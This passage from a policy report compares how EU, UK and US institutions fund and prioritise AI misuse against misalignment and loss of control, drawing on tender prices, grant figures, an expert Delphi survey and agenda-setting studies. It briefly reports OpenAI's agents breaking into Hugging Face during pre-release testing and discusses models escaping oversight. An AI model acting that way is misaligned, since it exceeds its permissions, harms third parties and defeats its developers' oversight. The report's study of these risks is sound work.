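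## Budgets, grants and research output of government AI institutes

Measuring spending avoids some of the problems of counting words. The meaning of "loss of control" can shift between two reports, but a euro spent on one risk can't be spent again on another. Budgets therefore reflect the scarcity behind the crowding-out claim more closely than texts do. Governments seldom set separate amounts for each risk, but the European Commission did in 2025, when its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, sought contractors to help test those models.

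### The European tender

The official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five lots each cover one type of risk and set similar tasks for contractors. The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm could occur and which thresholds should apply. They build evaluation tools for the Commission's private use, add existing public tests, write a standard procedure for assessing the risk, and brief the office on new models and incidents. On request, they carry out larger studies, such as uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. The sixth lot pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing models as agents.

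The notice's description of the lots gives no prices. The prices come second-hand from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by an adviser on EU procurement.

| Lot | Price | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.80m | 19.8% |
| Cyber offence | €2.00m | 22.0% |
| Loss of control | €1.80m | 19.8% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.20m | 13.2% |
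| Sociotechnical risks | €1.20m | 13.2% |
| Interface for evaluating agents | €1.08m | 11.9% |

The prices add up to €9.08m, the total that the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported before the call for bids opened. A Romanian listing of the call, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives an estimated value of €9.33m. The Commission may have raised its estimate after the newsletter came out. The extra €250,000 makes little difference to the share for loss of control, which would be between 19.3% and 22.0% of the larger total, depending on which lots the money went to.

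Weapons and cyber offence together get €3.8m, or 42% of the tender, which is 2.1 times the amount for loss of control. In US federal documents, cyberattacks and weapons lead misalignment by 2.9 to 1. Misuse leads in the European tender because it has more lots. The first four lots match the four risks that the EU's code of practice tells companies to assess, and loss of control gets €1.8m of their €6.8m, slightly more than the average of €1.7m.

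### Lots that are hard to assign

The sociotechnical lot is the easiest of the remaining three to classify. SamuelK describes it as covering bias, discrimination and threats to free speech or health, which are mostly neither misuse nor misalignment. The manipulation lot covers persuasive conversations and deceptive advice, which a fraudster or a misaligned system could use. The agent interface is useful for both risks because it lets the office watch models act through browsers and operating systems, as both a criminal's hacking agent and an agent that escapes its operator's control would.

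| Treatment | Misuse | Misalignment | Ratio | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber and loss of control only | €3.80m | €1.80m | 2.1 | 32% |
| Manipulation added to misuse | €5.00m | €1.80m | 2.8 | 26% |
| Manipulation and agent interface added to misuse | €6.08m | €1.80m | 3.4 | 23% |
| Agent interface added to misalignment | €3.80m | €2.88m | 1.3 | 43% |
| Manipulation and agent interface added to misalignment | €3.80m | €4.08m | 0.9 | 52% |

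Misalignment gets more funding than misuse only if both doubtful lots count entirely toward it. That is hard to defend, because the code of practice treats manipulation as something a model enables and the notice calls the agent interface cross-cutting. The most reasonable ratios are 2.1 and 2.8, which assume that the interface serves the two risks in proportion to their other funding.

These prices are estimates made before the bidding, and the winning bids may have been lower. They also partly reflect what each kind of work costs. SecureBio (2026), which is developing biological tests under the weapons lot, will compare AI systems with human experts, and virologists' time is expensive. Testing whether a model tries to escape oversight probably takes more computing and fewer outside specialists. The same €1.8m could therefore pay for more tests of loss of control than of weapons.

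### Who won the contracts

The weapons contract runs for three years. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists three consortium members and three subcontractors. Based on the price SamuelK gives, these six organisations share about €600,000 a year. According to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026), the sociotechnical work runs for a similar period, from January 2026 to the end of 2028. If all the lots last three years, the tender is worth about €3m a year, of which €600,000 is for loss of control.

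SamuelK wrote the post because AI safety organisations weren't bidding, and contracts worth millions were going to consultants who knew the paperwork better than the subject. Bidders need at least one significant earlier project, and SamuelK advises groups of fewer than 15 people to find a partner. Such conditions are harder to meet in a young field with few past contracts. A lot's price shows what the Commission was willing to pay for work on a risk, but the quality of the work depends on who can bid.

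The weapons contract, at least, went to AI safety specialists. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation whose stated aims include AI that is "aligned with human values", now leads a project on preventing misuse. It will also red-team models (attack them to find their weaknesses) for the manipulation lot. This work may crowd out alignment research by taking up researchers' time, or the money may support that research by keeping FAR.AI in business and giving it access to regulators. The size of the contract doesn't show which effect is larger. FAR.AI's staff timesheets from before and after the award would be more informative.

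### Staff of the EU AI Office

The tender pays for outside help. The AI Office's own employees probably cost at least as much, but while the tender sets a price for each lot, officials don't publish how they divide their time among risks. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. She gave these figures before the office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

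That is about 29% of the office. The European Commission's page lists six units, so the safety unit has nearly twice the average number of people. The unit oversees models that pose any systemic risk, including risks from weapons and hacking, so "safety" in its name doesn't mean misalignment. Similarly, "security" in the British institute's name doesn't mean misuse. Virkkunen added that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This suggests somewhat more expertise in misuse than in misalignment, though cybersecurity skills may also help with containing a model.

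Other reports give slightly different numbers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit at 36 people in late July. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a New York Times article that put it at about 40. Rounding, vacancies and different ways of counting contractors could easily account for the apparent drop and recovery across the three figures within a few months.

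The office as a whole has grown more slowly than it planned. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125 staff and a plan to recruit 35 more by the end of that year, which would have made about 160 if nobody left. Senior posts in the safety unit, including its head, were among those that were hard to fill. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter quotes Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, warning that governments were losing technical experts to better-paying companies. Advertised posts would be a better sign of an institute's interest in misalignment than staff counts, which don't distinguish institutes that can't hire misalignment researchers from those that don't want any.

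Staff time could change the European ratio considerably. Suppose the unit's staff cost €4m a year (40 people at €100,000 each). The tender is worth about €3m a year. Excluding the lots that are hard to assign, it provides about €1.27m a year for misuse and €0.6m for loss of control, a ratio of 2.1. If staff split their time equally between the two risks, including their cost lowers the ratio to 1.3 (€3.27m to €2.6m). If they spend three quarters of their time on misuse, including it raises the ratio to 2.7.

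Work on misuse also gets support from outside the AI Office. Pisonero Hernández mentions that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the office's parent department in the Commission, and that the department has a separate cybersecurity unit. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Loss of control has no comparable long-established EU agency, so figures for the AI Office alone probably understate misuse's lead across the EU's institutions.

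### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund entirely for research on misalignment. The UK government launched it in July 2025 with over £15m in backing, grants of up to £1m each, and up to £5m in cloud computing credits from Amazon, but didn't make clear whether the £15m included the credits. By February 2026 the total had reached £27m, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the first grants were going to 60 projects in eight countries. That averages £450,000 per project. The smallest grants were £50,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

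The British fund's £27m is 15 times the price of the EU's loss-of-control lot, even if a pound is counted as only one euro. But the fund supports researchers looking for new ways to make AI systems do what people intend, while the EU's contractors help a regulator test models that companies have already built.

Some of the British money comes from outside government. OpenAI contributed £5.6m, about 21% of the total and nearly half of the £12m increase since the launch. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon and several philanthropic funders also support the project, but the announcements don't list their individual contributions. Governments therefore contributed at most about £21.4m, and probably much less. The companies' share isn't policy attention, but the institute can fairly be credited with attracting it, since the government set up the fund and its staff run it.

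Canada's AI Safety Institute and its Australian counterpart are also among the funders, and the amounts of their funding are not published either. A country-by-country comparison could easily attribute their money to Britain, or count it twice if the Canadian and Australian governments also list it in their own accounts.

The trend depends on how an analyst treats the two announcements. The fund's total rose by 80%, from £15m to £27m, but the fund attracted £15m of new money in 2025 and £12m in early 2026, a fall of 20%. Adding the two headline figures to get £42m would count the original £15m twice. Leaving out OpenAI's contribution reduces the rise in the total from 80% to 43%, and if companies and philanthropists provided all of the increase, public funding didn't grow.

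The February announcement promised a second round of grants in summer 2026, but the institute now says on its project page that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Counting grants by award date would show British funding for alignment rising sharply in early 2026 and then stopping, even though the 60 projects could still be spending the money long afterwards. Spreading each grant over the life of its project would be more accurate. The EU tender has the same problem, with a call in 2025, contracts in 2026 and work until 2028.

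The page doesn't include a reason for the cancellation or delay of the second round. Misuse work may have crowded it out, since Britain's institute had by then taken its new name and set up a team on criminal misuse. The institute's alignment staff may also be busy with 60 new grant holders, to whom they offer regular advice. Showing that misuse work was the cause would require evidence that it took money or staff intended for the second round.

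### Other British contracts

The rest of the institute's spending is hard to divide between misuse and misalignment, even using contract notices. DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records the award of a contract worth up to £5m to Rethink Priorities UK. Cyber capabilities belong mostly to misuse and autonomous capabilities mostly to misalignment. The description doesn't specify how the work is split between them, and only repeats the institute's general mission of evaluating advanced models and finding ways to reduce their risks. The amount is also uncertain, because the notice gives an initial estimate of £2.5m for the same contract.

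Two smaller contracts fall under neither misuse nor misalignment. *International Resource* (2025), a notice from DSIT, the institute's parent department, covers delivery of the *International AI Safety Report* for £720,000. Another DSIT notice records a contract of about £64,000 to review the institute's risk assessment methods.

| Contract or fund | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | over £27m, partly private | Misalignment |
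| Cyber and autonomous capabilities | up to £5m | Both |
| *International AI Safety Report* | £720,000 | Both, and other risks |
| Review of risk assessment methods | about £64,000 | Any risk |

These figures are a poor guide to the institute's priorities because they leave out the work of its own staff. They show misalignment receiving more than five times as much as misuse, even if the whole £5m contract counts as misuse, which is the reverse of the European result. But the institute has to advertise a grant fund to attract applicants, and it has no similar reason to publicise the costs of a team that helps the Home Office with criminal misuse.

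The institute has recruited over 100 technical staff. Suppose that each costs £150,000 a year, for a total of £15m, and that the Alignment Project spends its £27m evenly over three years, or £9m a year. If 70% of staff time goes to misuse and 30% to misalignment, the institute and its partners spend £10.5m a year on misuse and £13.5m on misalignment. Spending on misuse is higher only if misuse takes up more than 80% of staff time. The staff costs and the three-year period are guesses, but with any realistic figures the division of staff would matter about as much as the size of the fund. A published breakdown of staff by team would do more to show which problem gets more money than further grant announcements would.

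### The United States

There is less evidence for the United States, and it suggests more attention to misuse than to misalignment. It includes NIST's guidance on managing misuse and an award from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to SecureBio for evaluations of biological threats. SecureBio's announcement doesn't include the amount, so the award can't be compared with the EU's €1.8m weapons lot.

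Budgets barely reflect guidance. Writing it takes a few officials' time, plus the time of everyone who comments on the drafts. Yet it can influence how every American developer tests its models, whereas a £5m contract may influence only the institute that signed it. A comparison of spending would put NIST's misuse guidance close to zero, which is too low as a measure of attention.

CAISI's contract and the EU's weapons lot also show that the same specialists serve more than one government. SecureBio will adapt its existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, to the Commission's framework. A test that one government has paid for is cheaper for the next, so later spending on biological risks may fall even if governments remain just as interested in them. Tests for misalignment might become cheaper in the same way, but only after someone has paid to develop them.

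### Counting projects

A count of projects, unlike a total of spending, can include work without a published price, but it requires an explicit rule for classifying each project. One possible rule uses the project's stated subject to classify it as misuse or misalignment, with loss of control treated as misalignment, and puts projects on both, or on risk in general, into a third group. The twelve projects described above are six European lots, four British contracts and funds, and two American items (NIST's guidance and CAISI's award to SecureBio).

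Five of the twelve are about misuse, if the EU's manipulation lot counts as misuse. Two are about misalignment: the EU's loss-of-control lot and the Alignment Project. Four belong in the third group, and the sociotechnical lot fits none of the three groups. The ratio of misuse to misalignment is therefore 2.5.

| Unit of count | Misuse | Misalignment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
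| Projects, with each British grant counted separately | 5 | 61 | 0.08 |
| Money, where a price is known | €5.0m | over €28.8m | under 0.2 |

The last row values a pound at only one euro, which understates the British money. The ratio changes by a factor of about 30 depending on the unit, and one fund, the Alignment Project, accounts for nearly all of that change. Without it, all three rows would show more projects or money for misuse. The twelve projects are also far from a complete list, and their sources differ. The British contracts appear in a public register, while the source for CAISI's award is a contractor's announcement of a different contract. The table therefore can't be used to calculate an overall ratio for the three governments, but it suggests that a survey of government spending should always show its result with and without the largest programme.

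A count of publications needs a similar rule and a few more decisions. A report on a new model may cover tests of its knowledge of viruses, its hacking skills and its willingness to obey, so counting tests is better than counting reports. A blog post and a paper about the same experiment should count once. The analyst must also decide which work to attribute to the institute. Researchers funded by the Alignment Project's 60 grants will mostly publish under their universities' names. A count of the British institute's own publications would miss their papers unless its staff were co-authors, even though the project's £27m fund dominates any count of money.

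Studies that bear on both risks should have a separate column, because splitting them equally pushes the ratio of misuse to misalignment studies towards 1. If an institute publishes 10 studies of misuse, 2 of misalignment and 20 that bear on both, the ratio for the clear cases is 5. Giving half of the shared studies to each risk changes the counts to 20 and 12, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio gets closer to 1 as the number of shared studies grows.

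### What spending and publications leave out

Governments keep some of this work secret, and probably more of it for misuse than for misalignment. A detailed account of where a model helps with making a nerve agent would help someone make one, and intelligence agencies don't publish what they learn about hackers. Studies of misaligned behaviour are usually less dangerous to share. Publication counts therefore probably overstate the share of institutes' attention that goes to misalignment. The bias may be smaller in the EU, because the Commission wants evaluation tools for all five risks, including loss of control, kept private so that companies can't train their models to pass the tests.

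The cost of research is also a poor guide to its importance. The £64,000 review of risk assessment methods could change how Britain's institute weighs every risk it studies. The Alignment Project's average grant is seven times as large and may produce a single negative result. Theoretical alignment research can require only one mathematician's salary, while a study of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory requires money for participants, supervision and equipment. If governments cared equally about misuse and misalignment and funded the research they thought necessary, they might still spend more on misuse.

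Money and staff can't make up for missing legal powers. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, request access to models and evaluate them itself. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, as Stan reports. But the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times article, this made it unclear whether the Act could be enforced when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The exemption probably matters more for misalignment than for misuse, because a misaligned model can do harm during its developer's own tests, whereas a criminal usually has to wait until the model is available. Even if the EU doubled the budget for the loss-of-control lot, it could still have little authority over pre-release testing, which is one of the stages where loss of control is most likely to begin.

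## Expert and public surveys as a yardstick

US federal documents and the European tender both give misuse more attention than misalignment, but misalignment is neglected only if it deserved more than it got. Judging that requires a yardstick. One candidate is expected harm, the likelihood of each outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that recommends dividing effort in proportion to expected harm. Other candidates are how worried experts are, how worried the public is, and how much a government can do about the risk.

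These standards can conflict. Suppose that misuse has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, misalignment has a 10% chance, and the two catastrophes would be equally bad. Dividing £30m in proportion to expected harm gives misuse £20m and misalignment £10m. But if another £10m would lower the risk from misuse by one percentage point and the risk from misalignment by two, the money would do more good spent on misalignment. If nobody knew how to reduce misalignment, a large budget for enforcing rules against it would be a waste, though a budget for research might not be.

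### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 types of risk in the MIT taxonomy. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The later questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers already filled in, which saved time but made it easiest for experts to keep those answers without reconsidering them.

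The team recruited experts by emailing people in its own database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, publishing a self-nomination form, and approaching professional networks. The first two methods produced 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys. The other experts, about 109 or 40% of the panel, presumably came through the form and the networks. Everyone needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

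For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, "substantial" harm includes 1 to 99 deaths, while "catastrophic" harm includes more than a million deaths or losses of at least $100 billion. Mean severity is the average of the levels, numbered from 1 to 5 and weighted by the points. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert assigns 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points to the five levels, which gives a mean severity of 2.55.

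Experts did this twice, once for a business-as-usual scenario in which governments and organisations continue what they already do, and once for a scenario that adds "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. In a separate question, everyone on the panel saw all 24 types and chose up to three that concerned them most.

### Misuse leads by a modest margin

| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Dangerous capabilities | Misalignment |
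|---|---|---|---|
| Experts claiming knowledge of the risk | 84 | 120 | 125 |
| Mean severity (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.49 | 3.44 or less |
| Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 21.0% | 21.5% | about 17% |
| Chance of catastrophe with added measures | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Experts naming it a top concern | 26.8% | 21.6% | 18% |

Two of the figures for misalignment are inferences. Saeri and colleagues report that the added measures lower the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by 8 points to 9%, so the chance without them must be about 17%. Misalignment is also not among their five most severe risks, the fifth of which scores 3.44, so its own score can be no higher than that.

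The 18% comes from a news article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, and is less certain. The article lists fraud as the experts' top concern, at 27%, but Saeri and colleagues give 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks. PPC Land probably confused the two types, whose numbers have already caused problems in the federal data. Its figure for misalignment could be wrong too, but the true figure can't be much higher, because misalignment isn't among the five most common concerns and so at most 21.6% of experts can have chosen it.

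Experts therefore rank the most serious kind of misuse above misalignment, by a ratio of about 1.2 for the chance of catastrophe and about 1.5 for top concerns (at least 1.2 if the 18% figure is too low). The published percentages for top concerns fit 213 respondents better than 272. If 213 is right, 57 people chose weapons and cyberattacks and about 38 chose misalignment. That gap of 19 people is about two standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, but it is not very large.

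The lead in likelihood is weaker. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks is 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes misalignment's 17%, and the interval for dangerous capabilities is 16.9% to 26.4%. These intervals are for the panel's average, and individual experts differ far more. With 84 raters, the interval for weapons and cyberattacks implies a standard deviation of nearly 30 points, so some experts must have put the chance of catastrophe close to zero and others well above half.

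The written comments on misalignment were similarly split. Some experts thought it implausible with current kinds of AI, and one argued that any harm would come from human values imprinted on the model. Others thought it unlikely but "rapidly catastrophic" if it happened. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

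### What the severity scale hides

Mean severity is a poor measure of expected harm because the severity levels are so far apart. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3.0, as does a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The first would kill fewer than 100 people, while the second would kill more than 500,000 on average.

The chance of catastrophe is a better yardstick, but it treats a million deaths and human extinction as the same outcome. That matters for misalignment because many people who worry about it are thinking of extinction. Misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe than weapons and cyberattacks are, but its expected harm from catastrophes would be higher if its average catastrophe were only 25% worse than theirs.

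The financial threshold probably favours misuse as well, because misuse produces a steady stream of recorded losses and misalignment has no comparable one. One expert reasoned that cyberattacks using AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which adds up to over $100 billion in five years. By that reasoning, ordinary cybercrime counts as a catastrophe even if nothing dramatic happens. Nobody knows how many of the other 83 experts reasoned the same way, but some of the 21% surely reflects accumulated routine losses.

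### Asking the public

Governments answer to voters as well as to specialists, so public concern is a reasonable standard too. But few surveys of experts or the public are suited to comparing concern about misuse with concern about misalignment. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier surveys of AI risk looked at AI as a whole, and that few systematically compared risks such as misuse and malfunction. The surveys they cite mainly questioned researchers and forecasters, but a public poll has the same problem if it asks only whether AI threatens humanity, because someone who fears terrorists using chatbots would give the same answer as someone who fears the chatbots themselves.

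A usable poll would ask the same people about both risks, in random order and with the same answer choices. It would also need plain wording, such as "people using AI to build weapons or attack computers" and "AI systems acting against the wishes of the people in charge of them", because few members of the public would know what "misalignment" means. The results would be biased toward misuse if that question listed five frightening crimes while the other had a single abstract sentence about control.

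The form of the question can change the ratio even if opinions stay the same. Suppose 80% of people say they are concerned about misuse and 70% about loss of control, a ratio of 1.1. If the pollster instead made them choose the more worrying risk, two thirds might choose misuse, a ratio of 2. Any comparison with the experts' 1.5 should therefore use a poll that also limited the number of choices.

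### The experts' order and the federal order

Misalignment ranks below dangerous capabilities and below weapons and cyberattacks, both in federal documents and among experts. Hung and colleagues counted 112 federal documents on weapons and cyberattacks and 38 on misalignment. That ratio of 2.9 to 1 is about twice the ratio in experts' top concerns. At the experts' ratio, 112 documents on weapons and cyberattacks would correspond to about 75 on misalignment.

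The next table divides the number of documents by the percentage of experts who chose each risk. It covers the experts' five most common concerns and misalignment.

| Risk type | Experts choosing it | Federal documents | Documents per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 22.1% | 130 | 5.9 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 123 | 5.7 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 112 | 4.2 |
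| Misalignment | 18% | 38 | 2.1 |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | 41 | 1.9 |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% | 21 | 0.9 |

By this standard, misalignment gets half as much attention as weapons and cyberattacks, but more than twice as much as power centralisation, the concentration of wealth and power among those who control AI. Loss of consensus reality, in which personalised misinformation leaves people without shared facts, gets slightly less attention than misalignment. Expert opinion is therefore stronger evidence that power centralisation is neglected than that misalignment is.

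The pattern also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve misuse. Hung and colleagues, like Franklin, observe that documents favour risks that fit existing rules or tools. The gaps tend to be where harm is technically or politically complex, or where responsibility is unclear. Both misalignment and power centralisation match that description.

The two sets of figures come from different times. The documents go back to January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT, and a bill from that year can't reflect what experts feared in late 2025. The survey took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so a survey today might well put misalignment higher, though the cyberattacks that year might have raised concern about misuse too.

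### Ratings are not budget shares

None of this means governments should give misuse 1.5 times as much money or text as misalignment. Hung and colleagues had the same problem when they compared documents with the Delphi panel's ratings of how vulnerable each industry is. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents that mention the industry. Most industries looked under-covered almost automatically, because experts gave them middling or high ratings while no industry could appear in every document. Hung and colleagues therefore use the gaps to rank industries, not to measure how much regulation is missing.

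Business-as-usual ratings also assume that existing protections stay in place, so a risk can get a low rating because governments already spend heavily on preventing it. Police forces, intelligence agencies and export controls, for example, already work against weapons and hacking. If the experts took this into account, their ratings reflect the danger that remains after that work. This helps somewhat in deciding where to add effort, but it is a poor basis for dividing the total.

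Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how tractable each risk is, but their scenario with added measures gives a hint. In the panel's estimates, those measures lower the chance of catastrophe by about 43% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 47% for misalignment, so the panel evidently didn't regard misalignment as hopeless. The description of the measures was deliberately brief, though, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing system. Saeri and colleagues also warn that higher ratings have more room to fall.

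### Who was on the panel

Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. If this inflated every rating equally, the ratio of misuse to misalignment would stay the same, but the panel's mix of specialists could change it. About 46% of the experts claimed knowledge of misalignment and 31% of weapons and cyberattacks. If 30% of the misalignment specialists and 8% of the other experts chose misalignment as a top concern, that would produce the overall 18%. At the same rates, a panel with only 20% misalignment specialists would produce about 12%, and the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 2.2. Recruiting the panel from biosecurity and policing conferences would probably raise the ratio further.

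Only 5% of the experts who gave an employer worked for a government, and another 4% worked for frontier AI companies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists safety experts from the British and South Korean institutes among the participants, so the government group included staff from at least two of the institutions whose priorities this report examines. Neither group was big enough to affect the averages much, but with so few officials, the panel knew more about AI than about what a ministry can realistically do.

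### Research money or legislation

A risk that deserves a lot of attention may still not deserve a law. Legislators can make it a crime to use AI to attack a hospital's computers without understanding how the AI works. A law against misaligned goals would need a reliable way to find out what a model's goals are, and researchers are still working on one. Paying for that research could be the best thing a government can do about misalignment for now. Britain's Alignment Project funds such research with £27m, but it would not appear in a count of laws.

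The argument has limits, because governments can regulate a risk they can't yet measure well. They can require companies to test for signs of misalignment, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The Delphi panel rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly or primarily responsible for most of the 24 types of risk, alongside the developers of general-purpose AI. But the question combined an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so, and its part in causing the harm, so a high rating doesn't show whether the experts wanted a law, a research grant or a better-staffed institute.

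## Tests of whether attention to one risk displaces another

Expert ratings may suggest that misalignment gets too little attention, but they can't show that attention to misuse is the reason. Showing that requires an estimate of how much attention misalignment would otherwise have received. It also requires a change in attention to misuse whose cause doesn't directly affect attention to misalignment.

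A simple correlation between attention to misuse and attention to misalignment can't show whether one displaces or supports the other. When companies release models that are better at both hacking and deceiving people, attention to both risks rises, which could hide any crowding out. A war or an election can lower both at once, which would also look as if attention to one risk supported attention to the other.

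### Olympic Games and foreign disasters

Eisensee and Strömberg solved a similar problem in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*. They asked whether television coverage makes the US government more likely to send relief after a natural disaster abroad. Severe disasters attract both coverage and relief, so the two would go together even if coverage had no effect. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked at what else was on the news, such as the Olympic Games, which take up time in evening broadcasts but don't affect how many people an earthquake kills.

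The study covered 5,212 disasters between 1968 and 2002, of which about 10% appeared on the US network news and about 20% received relief. A disaster during the Olympics was 5 percentage points less likely to get coverage and 6 points less likely to get relief. Busy news days in general had a similar effect. When the top three stories ran 2.4 minutes longer than usual, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3.

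If busy news affects relief only by reducing coverage, dividing the second figure by the first gives an effect of coverage of 3/4, or 75 percentage points. Using the Olympics and busy news together, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate 68 points, with a standard error of 25. That estimate applies only to disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points.

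The division is valid only if busy news has no other effect on relief, but a huge story might distract officials directly. To check, Eisensee and Strömberg left out the busiest third of each year. In another test, they left out the four Olympics that had become political issues themselves. The results held in both tests.

The Olympics would be less useful for testing whether misuse crowds out misalignment, because they would push both stories about criminals using AI and stories about models not following instructions off the news. But the same study found that a disaster was about 7% more likely to get coverage if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. The earlier coverage may have helped, although Eisensee and Strömberg caution that disasters may simply have been a prominent subject at the time. Misuse and misalignment are related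 subjects too, so it would be wrong to assume that one displaces coverage of the other the way the Olympics displace coverage of earthquakes.

### Competition between public issues

Agenda-setting research studies how issues gain the attention of the media, the public and governments. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992), a classic study in the field, tested the theory that attention is zero-sum, so that one issue can rise only if another falls. The theory assumes that everyone involved has limited capacity. A network newscast has about 22 minutes for news, and poll respondents name no more than four or five important issues on average, even when they can name as many as they like.

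Zhu compared news stories with opinion polls on the three issues that most concerned Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. With one competing issue, the model is:

Δ*P* = *b* × *M* × *Q* − *c* × *N* × *P*

Here *P* is the share of people who name an issue as the country's most important problem, and *M* is the number of news stories about it. *Q* and *N* are the same quantities for the competing issue. All four come from the previous week, and Δ*P* is the change since then. The first term represents people who switch from the competing issue because of coverage, and the second represents people who switch to it. The constants *b* and *c* measure how strong these effects are.

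The deficit and the Gulf conflict took attention from each other, with coefficients of about 0.5 in both directions. But stories about either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy. Stories about the recession had no statistically significant effect on concern about the other two.

Zhu concludes that competition is the norm because four of the six relationships have the predicted sign, but only two of those four are statistically significant. Zhu also estimated the 48 weekly opinion figures by drawing straight lines between 16 polls, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhu cites another study with exceptions that are at least as interesting for AI policy, in which coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing.

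Attention to misuse could either raise or displace attention to misalignment. Reporters who cover an AI-assisted cyberattack may add that the model carried out most of the attack by itself, which could raise concern about misalignment, as war stories raised concern about the recession. But terrorism and natural disasters are also related risks, and terrorism, like misuse, involves a human enemy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, disaster specialists complained that counterterrorism programmes had pushed preparation for floods and earthquakes down the agenda.

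### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing crowding out in AI, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three online surveys, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes are within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

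As intended, the existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effects on ratings of immediate harms, where distraction would appear as a negative number. The adjusted P-values account for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
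|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, and the only clearly significant one suggests that existential-risk stories make people more worried about immediate harms. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, which narrowly misses significance after adjustment. The third study didn't reproduce this drop, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. Its published P-value before adjustment (0.45) implies a standard error of about 0.15, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. The results make a large effect on public opinion unlikely, but *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements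 Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from the experiment that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

### The premises of the Distraction Argument

According to the Distraction Argument, talk about existential risk has four effects: technology executives dominate policy debates, hype and investment increase, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians draft laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues found the argument largely unsupported.

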